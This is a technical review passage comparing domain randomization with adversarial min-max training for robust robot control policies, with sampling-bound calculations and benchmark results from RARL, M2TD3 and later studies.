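A disturbance that can change at every step has at least as many uncertain quantities as the episode has steps. In RARL, the adversary applies a two-component force to the hopper's foot, and forces totaling six components to the half-cheetah's torso and feet. Over 1,000 steps, that comes to 2,000 numbers for the hopper and 6,000 for the half-cheetah. Pinto and colleagues doubted that random sampling could cover such a large space, which was one of their reasons for training an adversary.

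The coin-flip pushes described earlier are a small case of this problem. For a longer one, take an object whose position x changes according to

x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t),

where each push w(t) lies between −1 and 1 and the episode lasts 1,000 steps. An adversary that always chooses w = 1 moves the object 1,000 units. If the pushes are independent uniform draws, each has a variance of 1/3, so the final position has a variance of 1,000/3 and a standard deviation of about 18. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent draws, puts the chance of moving more than 900 units in either direction below 1 in 10¹⁷⁵.

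Holding w fixed for the whole episode replaces the 1,000 uncertain quantities with one. The object then moves 1,000w units, and a tenth of the draws move it more than 900 units in either direction. A trainer can also choose a number between one and 1,000 by drawing a push and holding it for part of the episode before drawing the next.

| Pushes drawn per episode | Steps each push lasts | Standard deviation of final position | Episodes that move the object more than 900 units |
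|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 577 | 10% |
| 2 | 500 | 408 | 1% |
| 5 | 200 | 258 | 1 in 61,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 183 | 1 in 1.9 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 | 18 | fewer than 1 in 10¹⁷⁵ |

With even ten random pushes per episode, training will almost never include the extreme case. Redrawing a disturbance more often, perhaps to add variety, may therefore make training much milder overall.

This example exaggerates the adversary's advantage because nothing controls the object. Suppose a policy observes x and cancels half of it at each step, so that x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t). The adversary can now push the object at most 2 units from zero, and random pushes give a standard deviation of about 0.67. The adversary's reach falls from 55 times the random standard deviation to 3 times, because old pushes fade quickly and only the last few add up. The number of disturbances that matter thus depends partly on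 the policy. The adversary has less advantage against a robot that corrects its errors quickly, and probably more against one with slow or weak motors.

Whether the policy should prepare for the 1,000-unit case depends on what causes the pushes. If they are independent from step to step, as some sensor noise is, min-max training would give up performance to guard against something that will almost certainly never happen. But the effects of modelling errors can add up without an adversary. Unmodelled friction, for example, opposes the robot's motion at every step. Random sampling can reproduce that pattern by drawing one friction coefficient per episode instead of an independent force at each step.

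Eysenbach describes a guarantee for maximum entropy reinforcement learning that covers a constant error in friction if the error is small enough. But the adversary in this guarantee can also change the system's behaviour at every step, as in a robust Markov decision process.

### Random and adversarial noise in classifiers

Research on classifiers, which assign inputs such as images to categories, shows how the gap between random and worst-case disturbances grows with the number of dimensions. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) compared the smallest change that alters a classifier's answer with the amount of random noise needed to alter it.

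If an input of d numbers lies at a distance r from a flat boundary between two answers, an adversary can cross the boundary by moving the input a distance r straight towards it. When d is large, a random direction is nearly parallel to the boundary, because only about 1/√d of its length is perpendicular to the boundary. Random noise therefore has to be about √d times as large as the adversary's change to cross the boundary. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the factor is roughly 390. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since some random directions point much more directly at the boundary than others.

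Fawzi and colleagues also analysed semi-random noise, where an adversary chooses the worst change within a random subspace of m dimensions. The change must then be about √(d/m) times r. This formula gives the purely random case when m is 1 and the fully adversarial case when m equals d, and it becomes quite precise once m reaches about 250. If m is 1% of d, the change must be about 10 times r. Fawzi and colleagues point out that a change of that size might still be imperceptible in a complex image, so an adversary can do a lot of damage by controlling a small part of the noise.

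These results extend to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. When m is 1% of d, the boundary's radius of curvature has to be at least about 500 times r. This condition is demanding, but Fawzi and colleagues report that their estimates closely matched the behaviour of state-of-the-art image networks.

The same square root explains most of the difference in the uncontrolled push example, where the adversary's 1,000 units were 55 times the random standard deviation. A factor of √1,000, or about 32, came from the lack of coordination between random pushes, and the remaining √3 from uniform draws usually being smaller than the largest allowed push. The semi-random case is closer to RARL, where the adversary controls only the forces at a few points. But Pinto and colleagues chose those points deliberately, so their adversary can probably do more harm than one confined to a random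 subspace of the same size.

Robots differ from image classifiers in many ways, including that a robot's policy can react to a disturbance during an episode. But the comparison shows why high dimension can be an argument for either training method. A system with many inputs can be very resistant to random noise, so a policy that will encounter only random noise may not need an adversary in training. For the same reason, good results under random noise are very weak evidence of resistance to coordinated disturbances.

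The earlier paper *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) built this difference into its definitions. It measures adversarial robustness by the smallest harmful change, while its measure of robustness to random noise allows a small share ε of the random directions to be harmful.

### What 459 random tests can establish

Control theorists also use random draws to put an upper bound on the share of harmful cases, and their best-known result seems to contradict the 29 million draws calculated earlier. Suppose an engineer has finished designing a controller and tests it on 459 randomly drawn systems. If it passes every test, the engineer can say with 99% confidence that it fails on at most 1% of systems. The required number of draws is the same whether two parameters are uncertain or two thousand.

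The method goes back to the 1990s. *A Sequential Learning Algorithm for Probabilistically Robust Controller Tuning* (2021) cites a 1996 paper by Tempo, Bai and Dabbene on explicit bounds for the minimum number of samples. The proof takes only a few steps:

- Suppose the controller fails on more than a share η of systems.
- Each independent draw then passes with a probability below 1 − η.
- All N draws pass with a probability below (1 − η)^N.
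- With η at 1% and N at 459, this probability is 0.99^459, or just under 1%.

A controller that fails on more than 1% of systems would therefore pass the whole test less than 1% of the time. The proof does not use the number of parameters.

In *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013), Alamo, Tempo and colleagues explain why engineers might settle for such a guarantee. Designing a controller that works on every system in a set is often NP-hard, and the approximations that computers can solve efficiently may be too conservative. They also give bounds for tests that tolerate some failures. For example, if the engineer decides in advance to accept up to five failures, 1,640 draws are enough for the same conclusion.

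The two calculations are compatible because they measure different things. With ten parameters, the failing region in the earlier example contains about one ten-millionth of the systems. A test with 459 draws will almost certainly miss it, but the test's conclusion that the controller fails on less than 1% of systems is still correct. The required number of draws doesn't grow with the number of parameters because the test is allowed to miss any failing region that contains less than 1% of the systems. Adding parameters can shrink a dangerous region below that 1% threshold.

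The same method works for returns. If the lowest return in 459 draws is 60, the engineer can be 99% confident that at most 1% of systems return less than 60. *Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-RoMulOC* (2016), which describes software for such analysis, calls the procedure worst-case performance estimation. That name can mislead, because the lowest sampled return is never below the true minimum and may be far above it.

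Suppose policy A scores 0 on one system in a thousand and 100 on the rest. A random sample of 459 systems has a 63% chance of including no failures, in which case the engineer records a worst return of 100. To show with 99% confidence that a policy fails on at most one system in a million, the engineer would have to test it on about 4.6 million sampled systems without a failure. To estimate the failing share rather than only bound it from above, the engineer can use the Chernoff bound, which in its usual form requires about 26,500 sampled systems for an estimate within one percentage point, also with 99% confidence.

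The guarantee also applies only to the distribution used for the test. If some systems are up to five times as likely in reality as in the test, the share that fails could rise from 1% to 5%. A min-max guarantee doesn't have this weakness if training has found the true worst system and the real machine is in the set.

### Testing a policy that sampling helped to design

The figure of 459 applies only if the engineer fixed the controller before drawing the test systems. If the policy trained on those same systems, it may have adapted to them, and passing is much weaker evidence. Control theorists have derived guarantees for this harder problem. Vidyasagar used statistical learning theory to bound how far a design can adapt to its sample, and Calafiore and Campi developed a method for designs that reduce to convex optimisation. In 2001, Vidyasagar also proposed optimising average performance,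 in a form that Fujinami and colleagues describe as similar to domain randomization.

These design guarantees usually need far more samples. Alamo and colleagues note that the explicit bounds can be overly conservative and grow at least linearly with the number of decision variables, the quantities the designer can adjust. In a neural network, these are the weights. The hopper policy in RARL has about 5,000 weights, and training it isn't a convex problem.

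It takes much less work to train the policy first, by any method, and then test it on newly drawn systems. The engineer can retrain a policy that fails and test it on another fresh sample, but with enough attempts a bad policy will eventually pass by luck. Alamo and colleagues study procedures that compensate by gradually enlarging the test. For example, an engineer could divide the 1% error allowance so that attempt k gets a share proportional to 1/k². The first attempt then needs 508 draws and the tenth needs 966, a modest increase.

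This kind of test works equally well for a policy trained on average return and for one trained against an adversary. It can support a claim that failures are rare, but it can't replace a search for the worst system if a single failure would be unacceptable.

### Searching among many parameters

In Abdullah and colleagues' method, WR²L, an adversary can look for a bad system without covering the whole set of allowed systems, which contains every system close enough to a reference system ξ₀. WR²L measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance between two systems' next-state distributions, which is roughly the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by how far it moves. This measure allows the simulator to be slightly wrong all the time or very wrong on rare occasions.

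The adversary estimates the gradient g, which shows how the return changes as each parameter changes. It then moves to the system in the set that would have the lowest return if the return kept changing at that rate:

ξ_new = ξ₀ − √(2ε / (gᵀH⁻¹g)) · H⁻¹g.

Here ε sets the size of the set, and the matrix H describes how quickly the distance from ξ₀ grows as the parameters change. After several such steps, the policy trains on the resulting system, and the search starts again.

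Estimating a gradient takes far fewer simulations than covering the set. With ten parameters and no noise in the returns, eleven systems would be enough: the current system and ten others, each with a small change to one parameter. WR²L instead uses random draws close to the current system. Abdullah and colleagues concede that these draws also come from a high-dimensional space, but they argue that estimating the gradient could be easier than finding the worst system.

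The adversary's advantage over random sampling depends on how the robot fails. If the robot slows down gradually as its torso gets heavier and the floor gets more slippery, the gradient points towards the bad systems. If it walks perfectly until all ten parameters are bad and then falls, the gradient is zero everywhere else, and the adversary is no more likely to find the failure than random sampling.

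Abdullah and colleagues tested their claim about many parameters on 1,000 simulated hoppers and 1,000 half-cheetahs. They varied 11 parameters of the hopper, including the density of each body part and the damping of each joint, and 21 of the half-cheetah. On the hopper, most returns were around 1,000 after ordinary training and around 3,000 after WR²L. On the half-cheetah, returns after WR²L clustered around 4,500, while those after ordinary training were spread almost evenly over a wide range. WR²L achieved this even when only torso density and friction varied in training, and its returns improved further when all the parameters varied.

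These are good results, but they don't show that sampling fails with many parameters, because no policy in the comparison trained on randomly sampled systems. Abdullah and colleagues wanted to include EPOpt but could not find its code. The test systems were random draws, and a thousand draws have only about a 0.002% chance of including a hopper with all 11 parameters in their worst fifths. The experiment therefore mostly measured typical performance, which domain randomization tries to maximise.

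Other experiments also suggest that "hardly applicable" is too strong. Vuong and colleagues achieved their gains with 9 randomized parameters on the hopper and 15 on the walker. Their samples can't have covered every combination of values, but a policy may not need to see them all if similar systems call for similar actions. However, Mehta and colleagues found that policies trained with uniform sampling gave inconsistent results in a simulated arm task with eight varied parameters. Active sampling improved both performance and consistency, still without a min-max objective.

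Adding uncertain quantities also creates problems for min-max training. The adversary may find systems that can't exist. Abdullah and colleagues first represented the system with a neural network and let the adversary change any of its weights. The adversary produced pendulums whose angle changed while their angular velocity did not, and the problem was worse on more complex robots. They then limited the adversary to the simulator's physical parameters, which kept the motion physically valid. The known bound on the excess cost of robust control can also grow with the number of unknowns, as the linear analysis showed.

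### What an average does with the bad systems it finds

When few parameters vary, random sampling removes the main reason to train an adversary, because the trainer will encounter the difficult systems anyway. That alone doesn't justify maximising the average. Suppose again that a system is difficult when each of its d parameters lies in its worst fifth. Policy A scores 0 on difficult systems and 100 on the rest, while policy B scores 80 on every system.

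| Parameters that must all be bad | Average of policy A | Average of policy B | Minimum of policy A | Minimum of policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 2 | 96 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 3 | 99.2 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 10 | 99.99999 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

With two parameters, a trainer who draws 74 systems will probably include a difficult one, but A still does better on average by 16 points. If the trainer drew a million systems, about 40,000 would be difficult and the result would be the same. More draws make the estimate of the average more accurate, but they don't give the difficult systems any more weight. Lanier and colleagues worry about such low-weight cases.

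The low-dimensional argument therefore concerns how to find bad systems and leaves open how to train on them. A trainer who has sampled the set well can maximise the minimum over the samples or train on the worst fraction, as EPOpt does. With two parameters, 21 values of each make a grid of 441 systems. The trainer could run the policy on all of them, update it on the worst one and repeat, with no second network. A grid can miss a failure that occupies a very small region, and chance within an episode can make an easy system look like the worst. Even so, having few parameters makes min-max training easier and an adversary less necessary.

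Averaging is enough if one policy can do nearly as well as possible on every system, since that policy has the highest average and roughly the highest minimum. This may happen more often when few parameters vary, because a policy with memory has fewer unknowns to work out from the robot's first movements. But even with one uncertain parameter, a light robot and a heavy one may need different first actions, and a policy that can't yet tell them apart has to compromise.

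Training on randomly sampled systems may not find a policy that does well on every system, even when one exists. In Mehta and colleagues' lunar lander task, a quarter of the uniformly sampled engine strengths were difficult, yet the policies trained on these samples still failed at those strengths. Training on the difficult strengths alone gave a policy that did better over the whole range. This suggests that the problem was learning, rather than finding bad systems or using the average as the objective.

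Their puck-pushing task, with two uncertain parameters, may show how this happens. During training with uniform sampling, the policy lost good behaviour it had learned earlier, which Mehta and colleagues compare to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. The half-cheetah that Vinitsky and colleagues trained with two varied parameters may be another such learning failure. In cases like these, changing the mix of training systems can help even when random draws already cover the set. A trainer can do that with a narrower range or a better sampler before turning to an adversary.

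## Measured results when one to three parameters vary

When no more than three parameters are uncertain, experimenters can test a trained policy on a grid that spans the whole uncertainty set and find its lowest return. Two studies, from 2022 and 2024, did this for simulated robots. Min-max training usually gave a higher minimum return but a lower average than domain randomization. When the parameters varied over a narrow range, domain randomization did better on both measures.

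### How M2TD3 looks for the worst system

*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M2TD3, a min-max method for uncertain parameters that stay fixed during each episode. One of the paper's examples is a factory whose robot arms differ slightly from one another, while each arm's properties stay constant. M2TD3 builds on TD3, a standard learning algorithm with two kinds of network. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return from taking an action in a given state. Training adjusts the actor towards actions with high estimates.

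M2TD3's critic receives the system parameters ξ in addition to the state and action that an ordinary critic receives. These parameters are known during training because the simulator uses them. The critic can therefore estimate the current policy's return on any system in the set without a new simulation. The policy never receives ξ, so it can run on a robot whose parameters nobody has measured.

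Averaging the critic's estimates Q over a batch of stored states gives a score for a policy with weights θ on a system ξ:

J(θ, ξ) = average over stored states s of Q(s, π(s), ξ).

M2TD3 then takes two small gradient steps at the same time, both of size λ:

θ ← θ + λ · (gradient of J with respect to θ)

ξ ← ξ − λ · (gradient of J with respect to ξ)

One step improves the policy on the candidate system ξ, and the other changes ξ so that the policy does worse. RARL instead holds the adversary fixed while it trains the policy, and then the reverse. Tanabe and colleagues think this can prevent RARL from converging.

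A single candidate for the worst system can get stuck on one that is worse than its neighbours while a much worse one lies elsewhere in the set. M2TD3 therefore keeps five candidates. At each update, the policy trains against the candidate with the lowest estimated return, and only that candidate moves. The algorithm redraws a candidate at random if it comes too close to another, or if it has been the worst in about 5% or fewer of recent updates. This matters because the worst system can change as the policy learns. On a half-cheetah with uncertain friction, the worst friction value shifted between 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 during training, and the selected candidates roughly followed it.

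The critic must be trained on systems from across the whole set to give useful estimates, so the trainer draws systems uniformly for the first 100,000 steps. After that, it draws them from around the five candidates, widely at first and more closely later. It moves any draw outside the range to the nearest edge.

Tanabe and colleagues tested different numbers of candidates on an inverted pendulum whose pole mass ranged from 1 to 31. The highest possible return is 1,000, and each ± value is one standard error over ten training runs.

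| Version of M2TD3 | Worst-case return | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 577 ± 129 | 810 ± 90 |
| Five candidates (standard) | 822 ± 113 | 966 ± 25 |
| Ten candidates | 907 ± 89 | 989 ± 11 |
| Five, without redrawing those that are seldom the worst | 541 ± 145 | 690 ± 125 |
| Five, without redrawing those close to another | 907 ± 88 | 908 ± 88 |

More candidates gave a higher minimum, but only the difference between one candidate and ten is clearly larger than chance would explain. Five candidates were no better than one unless the algorithm kept replacing those that were seldom the worst. These results come from one task with one uncertain parameter.

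A softer version, SoftM2TD3, trains its policy on a weighted average over all five candidates, where each candidate's weight is the share of recent updates in which it was the worst.

### The 2022 comparison on nineteen tasks

Tanabe and colleagues created 19 tasks from six simulated robots by making one, two or three of each robot's masses or friction coefficients uncertain. They trained each method ten times per task, using 2 million steps for one uncertain parameter, 4 million for two and 5 million for three. Domain randomization also used TD3 and sampled systems uniformly.

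For the test, they took ten evenly spaced values of each parameter, which gives 10, 100 or 1,000 systems, and ran each policy for 30 episodes on every system. The worst-case score is the lowest 30-episode average on the grid, and the average score is the mean over the grid. Some of the results, rounded:

| Robot and uncertain parameters | Worst case: M2TD3 | Worst case: domain randomization | Average: M2TD3 | Average: domain randomization |
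|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum: pole mass | 822 | 318 | 966 | 932 |
| Half-cheetah: friction | 3,140 | 3,190 | 3,890 | 5,930 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot: torso mass | 3,840 | 3,510 | 4,510 | 5,250 |
| Ant: torso mass and one leg's mass | 4,130 | 1,640 | 5,440 | 6,320 |
| Hopper: friction and torso mass | 533 | 468 | 2,510 | 1,890 |
| Walker: friction, torso mass and thigh mass | 1,940 | 1,320 | 4,270 | 4,480 |

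M2TD3 had the higher mean worst-case score on 13 of the 19 tasks, and domain randomization had the higher average score on 13. M2TD3 had the better worst-case score on 4 of the 8 tasks with one varying parameter, 5 of the 6 with two, and 4 of the 5 with three.

This is only weak evidence that an adversary helps more as parameters are added. Two of the eight one-parameter tasks are repeats with deliberately narrowed ranges, and without them the one-parameter count is 4 of 6. The added parameters also have very wide ranges. The ant's leg normally has a mass of 0.04, but its range runs from 0.01 to 3.0, up to 75 times the normal value. The hopper's torso normally has a mass of 3.53, which lies outside its range of 0.1 to 3.0. Tasks with more parameters are therefore harder in other ways too, and they also get more training.

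Many of the gaps are also small compared with the spread between runs. If we count only gaps more than twice their standard error, M2TD3 has the better worst case on seven tasks, domain randomization has it on one, and the other eleven are undecided. Of M2TD3's seven tasks, two have one varying parameter, four have two, and one has three. These results are fairly good evidence that M2TD3 has a better worst case, but poor evidence that its advantage grows with the number of parameters.

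The pendulum result closely matches the ten-system example. Over ten pole masses, domain randomization averaged 932 out of 1,000, a total loss of 680 points. Its worst score was 318, a loss of 682, so apart from rounding, the whole loss came from a single mass at the light end of the range. But unlike policy B's, M2TD3's robustness did not lower its average, which was slightly higher than domain randomization's.

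On the hopper with two uncertain parameters, M2TD3's average was a third higher than that of domain randomization, so domain randomization did not reach the best achievable average, even though its objective is to maximise the average. It also fell short on the half-cheetah in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments.

### What else differed between the methods

M2TD3 and domain randomization differ in more than their objectives. M2TD3's critic receives the system parameters as well as the state and action, while the critic in domain randomization receives only the state and action. M2TD3 also does more of its training on difficult systems. Tanabe and colleagues did not test an averaging policy with M2TD3's critic and choice of systems, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the max-min objective.

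SoftM2TD3 comes closest to that missing test. It had a higher worst-case score than domain randomization on 15 of the 19 tasks, compared with 13 for M2TD3, so a policy can get most of the benefit without training strictly against the single worst candidate.

The underlying learning algorithm mattered too. Tanabe and colleagues also ran their method on DDPG, the older algorithm that TD3 improves on. This version achieved a higher worst-case return than domain randomization with TD3 on only 7 of the 19 tasks. On the ant with uncertain torso mass, its worst-case return was 1,280, compared with 3,840 for M2TD3.

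The DDPG version also allows a fairly clean comparison with M3DDPG, another min-max method built on DDPG. The DDPG version assumes that the uncertain parameters stay fixed during an episode, while M3DDPG assumes that the worst parameters can change at every step. The parameters stayed fixed in the tests, and the DDPG version had the higher worst-case score on 17 of the 19 tasks. On the half-cheetah with uncertain friction, it scored 2,240 and M3DDPG scored −130. Tanabe and colleagues conclude that M3DDPG trains against a stronger adversary than necessary and becomes too cautious. When the unknown is a mass or a friction coefficient, training against an adversary that can change it within an episode may lower even the worst-case score.

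### Why averaging won when the range was narrow

The narrowed tasks cut off the upper end of the friction range and left everything else the same.

| Robot and friction range | Worst case: M2TD3 | Worst case: domain randomization | Average: M2TD3 | Average: domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, 0.1 to 4.0 | 3,140 | 3,190 | 3,890 | 5,930 |
| Half-cheetah, 0.1 to 3.0 | 5,270 | 6,760 | 6,000 | 8,110 |
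| Hopper, 0.1 to 3.0 | 621 | 528 | 2,680 | 2,570 |
| Hopper, 0.1 to 2.0 | 2,880 | 3,420 | 2,960 | 3,440 |

On both narrowed ranges, domain randomization's worst score was higher than M2TD3's average. Policies with a much better minimum therefore existed, but M2TD3 did not find them, even though it is trained to maximise the minimum. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that the max-min problem is harder to optimise than the average, and that a policy with a high average also tends to have a high minimum when returns vary little across the set.

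On the narrowed hopper task, M2TD3 had little room to improve on domain randomization's minimum. A policy's minimum can't exceed its average, so the best possible minimum can't exceed the best possible average. If domain randomization's average of 3,440 was the best possible, a max-min method could raise the minimum by at most 20 points, because domain randomization's minimum was already 3,420. Even a small loss from less successful training would outweigh that gain. On the wider hopper range, the same calculation gives a maximum gain of about 2,000 points.

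The hopper result is the less certain of the two, because the gap of 540 is only about 1.6 times its standard error. But M2TD3 showed little advantage there even over TD3 trained only at the standard friction, which had a minimum of 2,840 and an average of 2,970, both almost the same as M2TD3's.

As in the earlier torso-mass example, the upper limit of the range affected the worst score far more than the average. Lowering the limit from 3.0 to 2.0 multiplied domain randomization's worst score on the hopper by more than six and raised its average by a third.

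### Three parameters in the 2024 benchmark

Zouitine and colleagues repeated part of this comparison for their benchmark suite. They used the three-parameter ranges from 2022 and the published code for M2TD3, with ten training runs of 5 million steps for each method on five robots. All the methods built on TD3. They rescaled each robot's scores so that ordinary TD3 training on the standard system got 0 and M2TD3 got 1, then averaged over the robots.

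| Training method | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.3 |
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 |
| An adversary that mixes its actions into the robot's | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Domain randomization achieved about half of M2TD3's improvement in the worst case and considerably more in the average. RARL raised the minimum a little but did worse on average than ordinary training, which Zouitine and colleagues see as a sign that robust methods can produce policies of little practical use. In the worst case, domain randomization beat RARL on the half-cheetah, hopper and walker and lost to it on the ant and a humanoid that has to stand up. (Their text has this the wrong way round, but the raw and rescaled scores agree.)

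Since the ranges are the same, we can put the raw worst-case scores from the two studies side by side.

| Robot, three uncertain parameters | 2022: M2TD3 | 2022: domain randomization | 2024: M2TD3 | 2024: domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 100 | −320 | 2,323 | 20 |
| Half-cheetah | 930 | 1,090 | 2,032 | 2,211 |
| Hopper | 284 | 210 | 274 | 245 |
| Humanoid standing up | 62,000 | 54,100 | 71,901 | 64,887 |
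| Walker | 1,940 | 1,320 | 2,214 | 1,318 |

M2TD3 had the higher worst-case mean on the same four robots in both studies. This agreement adds some evidence, because in each study the ant is the only robot on which the gap is more than twice its standard error. The scores themselves were less consistent: M2TD3's worst-case return on the ant was 100 in the first study and 2,323 in the second, with the same parameter ranges and amount of training, perhaps because the simulator had changed in between.

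Rescaling can also make a difference that is within the noise look large. On the humanoid, domain randomization got a rescaled score of 0.04 and M2TD3 got 1, but the raw scores differ by 11%, and the spread between runs is several times larger than that difference. Leaving out the humanoid raises domain randomization's worst-case score from 0.52 to 0.64.

The ant shows the trade-off between the two objectives most clearly. In 2024, domain randomization averaged 7,501 with a minimum of 20, while M2TD3, the min-max method, averaged 5,577 with a minimum of 2,323. The min-max average was about a quarter lower, but the robot still moved on its worst system. On the half-cheetah, domain randomization had a slightly higher minimum and also a higher average, 6,170 against 4,001. Zouitine and colleagues think the half-cheetah has little need for cautious training because it stays balanced even when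 its mass or friction changes.

### What a grid can and cannot reveal

Testing on a grid shows where a policy fails and how badly, but not what happens between the grid points. The pendulum was tested at ten pole masses, starting with 1.0, 4.3 and 7.7. The randomized policy failed at 1.0 and did well at the other nine. Since the change from failure to success could occur anywhere between 1.0 and 4.3, the policy could fail on anything from almost none of the mass range to about 11% of it.

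An evenly spaced grid can also give most of the weight to systems that nobody would build. The ant's leg normally has a mass of 0.04, but nine of the ten test values are at least eight times that, so the average in these tests is mostly over ants with unrealistically heavy legs. This average is a fair test of domain randomization's objective, because the trainer drew from the same wide range, but it is a poor measure of performance on ants close to the standard one.

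Grids also include the corners of the set, where every parameter is at one end of its range. Uniform sampling rarely reaches them. With three parameters, the chance that a draw lands within half a grid step of a given corner is (1/18)³, or 1 in 5,832. Five million training steps make about 5,000 full-length episodes, so domain randomization would train near that corner about once. When M2TD3 draws a value outside a parameter's range, it moves the value to the nearest end of the range. If one of its candidates is in a corner, about an eighth of the draws around that candidate therefore land exactly on the corner. Much of M2TD3's better minimum may come from this extra training at the edges, and one could train an averaging policy there just as often without a max-min objective.

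Noise tends to push the reported minimum below the true one. Suppose a policy is equally good on every system, and its return has a standard deviation of 500 between episodes. With 30 episodes per system, the lowest average will typically be about 140 points below the true value on a grid of 10 systems and about 300 below on a grid of 1,000. With five episodes per system, the number used in the 2024 benchmark, the shortfall on 1,000 systems would be about 720. The shortfall is largest for policies with erratic returns, and worst-case scores from grids of different sizes aren't comparable.

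A low minimum return doesn't show whether a better one was possible. Both methods scored below 300 on the worst hopper in both studies. The training may have been poor, or the set may contain hoppers that no policy could keep upright. Calculating regret would distinguish these explanations, but it requires the best achievable return on each system, which neither study measured.

### A 2025 test against generated bad episodes

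More recent work has compared M2TD3 and domain randomization with methods that need no list of uncertain parameters. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) proposed AD-RRL, which trains on one standard system. It learns a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a plausible episode through many small corrections. At each correction, AD-RRL pushes the episode towards a lower predicted return. AD-RRL then trains the policy on these episodes. A cap on the pushes makes this a form of CVaR training, applied to episodes instead of systems.

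Foffano and colleagues varied physical properties such as body mass, friction and gravity after training. They report that AD-RRL achieved higher returns than both M2TD3 and domain randomization across these changes, although its return still fell when a change was extreme. They suspect this is because the model generates only episodes that are plausible on the standard system, so the policy seldom trains on episodes like those from a very different system.

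Their scores on the unmodified robots help interpret that comparison. AD-RRL builds on PolyGRAD by adding a push towards bad episodes.

| Robot, standard physics | AD-RRL | PolyGRAD | M2TD3 | Domain randomization with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,280 | 3,347 | 362 | 2,316 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,126 | 3,879 | 3,117 | 2,429 |
| Walker | 4,358 | 3,489 | 2,948 | 2,385 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 635 | 1,000 |
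| Reacher, a two-jointed arm | −4.0 | −4.5 | −21.3 | −15.8 |

M2TD3's score of 362 on the standard hopper is very low. In the 2022 tests, it averaged 2,680 over a wide range of frictions. A policy that can hardly hop on the standard robot has failed to learn the task, so its results under changed physics are weak evidence about the max-min objective. Shorter training may partly explain the low score, since every method here had 1.5 million steps and the 2022 tests used at least 2 million. Neither M2TD3 nor domain randomization is consistently better in the table, and the two used different learning algorithms.

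The comparison with PolyGRAD is more informative because the two methods share most of their design. The push towards bad episodes reduced performance by 2% on the standard hopper, well within the error, and Foffano and colleagues found that it made the policy more robust to changed physics. This supports a softened worst-case objective over averaging on a single system, but the comparison doesn't include averaging over many systems.

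### A wider comparison in 2026

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested many more methods and kinds of change. Its main comparison covers 20 algorithms, 14 of them robust, under 220 altered conditions in locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control, with five training runs per algorithm. It includes domain randomization and RARL but not M2TD3, so it can't directly update the 2022 and 2024 results.

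Each task's scores are scaled so that two fixed reference returns equal 0 and 100. The robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones under the mildest quarter of changes, but only 5.1 points higher under the harshest quarter, where engineers would need the improvement most. The robust methods include domain randomization, so these figures measure the benefit of training for variation in general and don't compare optimizing the average return with optimizing the minimum.

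The results for each kind of change are more relevant to that choice. Domain randomization, combined with the learning algorithm SAC, scored highest when the robot's dynamics changed or its commands arrived late. ATLA-SA, which trains a policy against an adversary that alters what the policy observes, scored highest when the observations or actions were wrong. This fits the earlier argument about the number of uncertain quantities, since observation errors can change at every step.

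Chen and colleagues caution, however, that the ranking depends on the tasks and on the particular changes tested.

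## Whether min-max training finds the solution it aims for

On two narrowed friction ranges, domain randomization found policies with a higher minimum return than M2TD3 did, although M2TD3 trains to maximise that minimum. Results like these support the objection that min-max training often fails to reach its worst-case objective, even though that objective may be the right one. Domain randomization improves one policy on a fixed mix of systems, whereas min-max training also trains an adversary, and each change to the policy or the adversary changes the other's problem.

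### Overshooting in turns

Tanabe and colleagues show what can go wrong with a function of two numbers:

f(x, y) = y² − x² + αxy.

The policy chooses x to make f large, and the adversary chooses y to make f small. The solution is x = y = 0. This is an easy problem by the standards of the field, since each side has a single best reply to any choice by the other. Suppose the two sides take turns, and each moves all the way to its best reply:

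- For a fixed y, the slope in x is −2x + αy, so the best reply is x = (α/2)y.
- For a fixed x, the slope in y is 2y + αx, so the best reply is y = −(α/2)x.
- One full round therefore turns y into −(α²/4)y.

The error shrinks if α is below 2 and grows if α is above 2. With α = 3, each round multiplies the size of the error by 2.25. Starting from y = 1, the adversary's next three choices are −2.25, 5.06 and −11.39, and after ten rounds the error is more than 3,000.

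Small gradient steps avoid this. With α = 3 and a step size of 0.1, simultaneous steps are

x ← x + 0.1(−2x + 3y) and y ← y − 0.1(2y + 3x),

where both updates use the old values. Each step multiplies the distance from the solution by √(0.8² + 0.3²), or about 0.85. The step size still matters, because above about 0.31 simultaneous steps diverge too.

| How the two sides move (α = 3, small steps of size 0.1) | Long-run change in the error per round |
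|---|---|
| Best replies, in turn | × 2.25 |
| Small steps, at the same time | × 0.85 |
| Small steps, in turn | × 0.80 |
| Best reply by the adversary, then a small step by the policy | × 0.35 |

The divergence therefore comes from each side moving too far before the other responds, not from taking turns. With a step size of 0.1, this example converges when each side takes up to seven steps per turn and diverges when each takes eight. Small steps taken in turn converge slightly faster than simultaneous ones, which fits the finding in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) that alternating steps are much faster when both methods converge. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) cites experiments with similar results.

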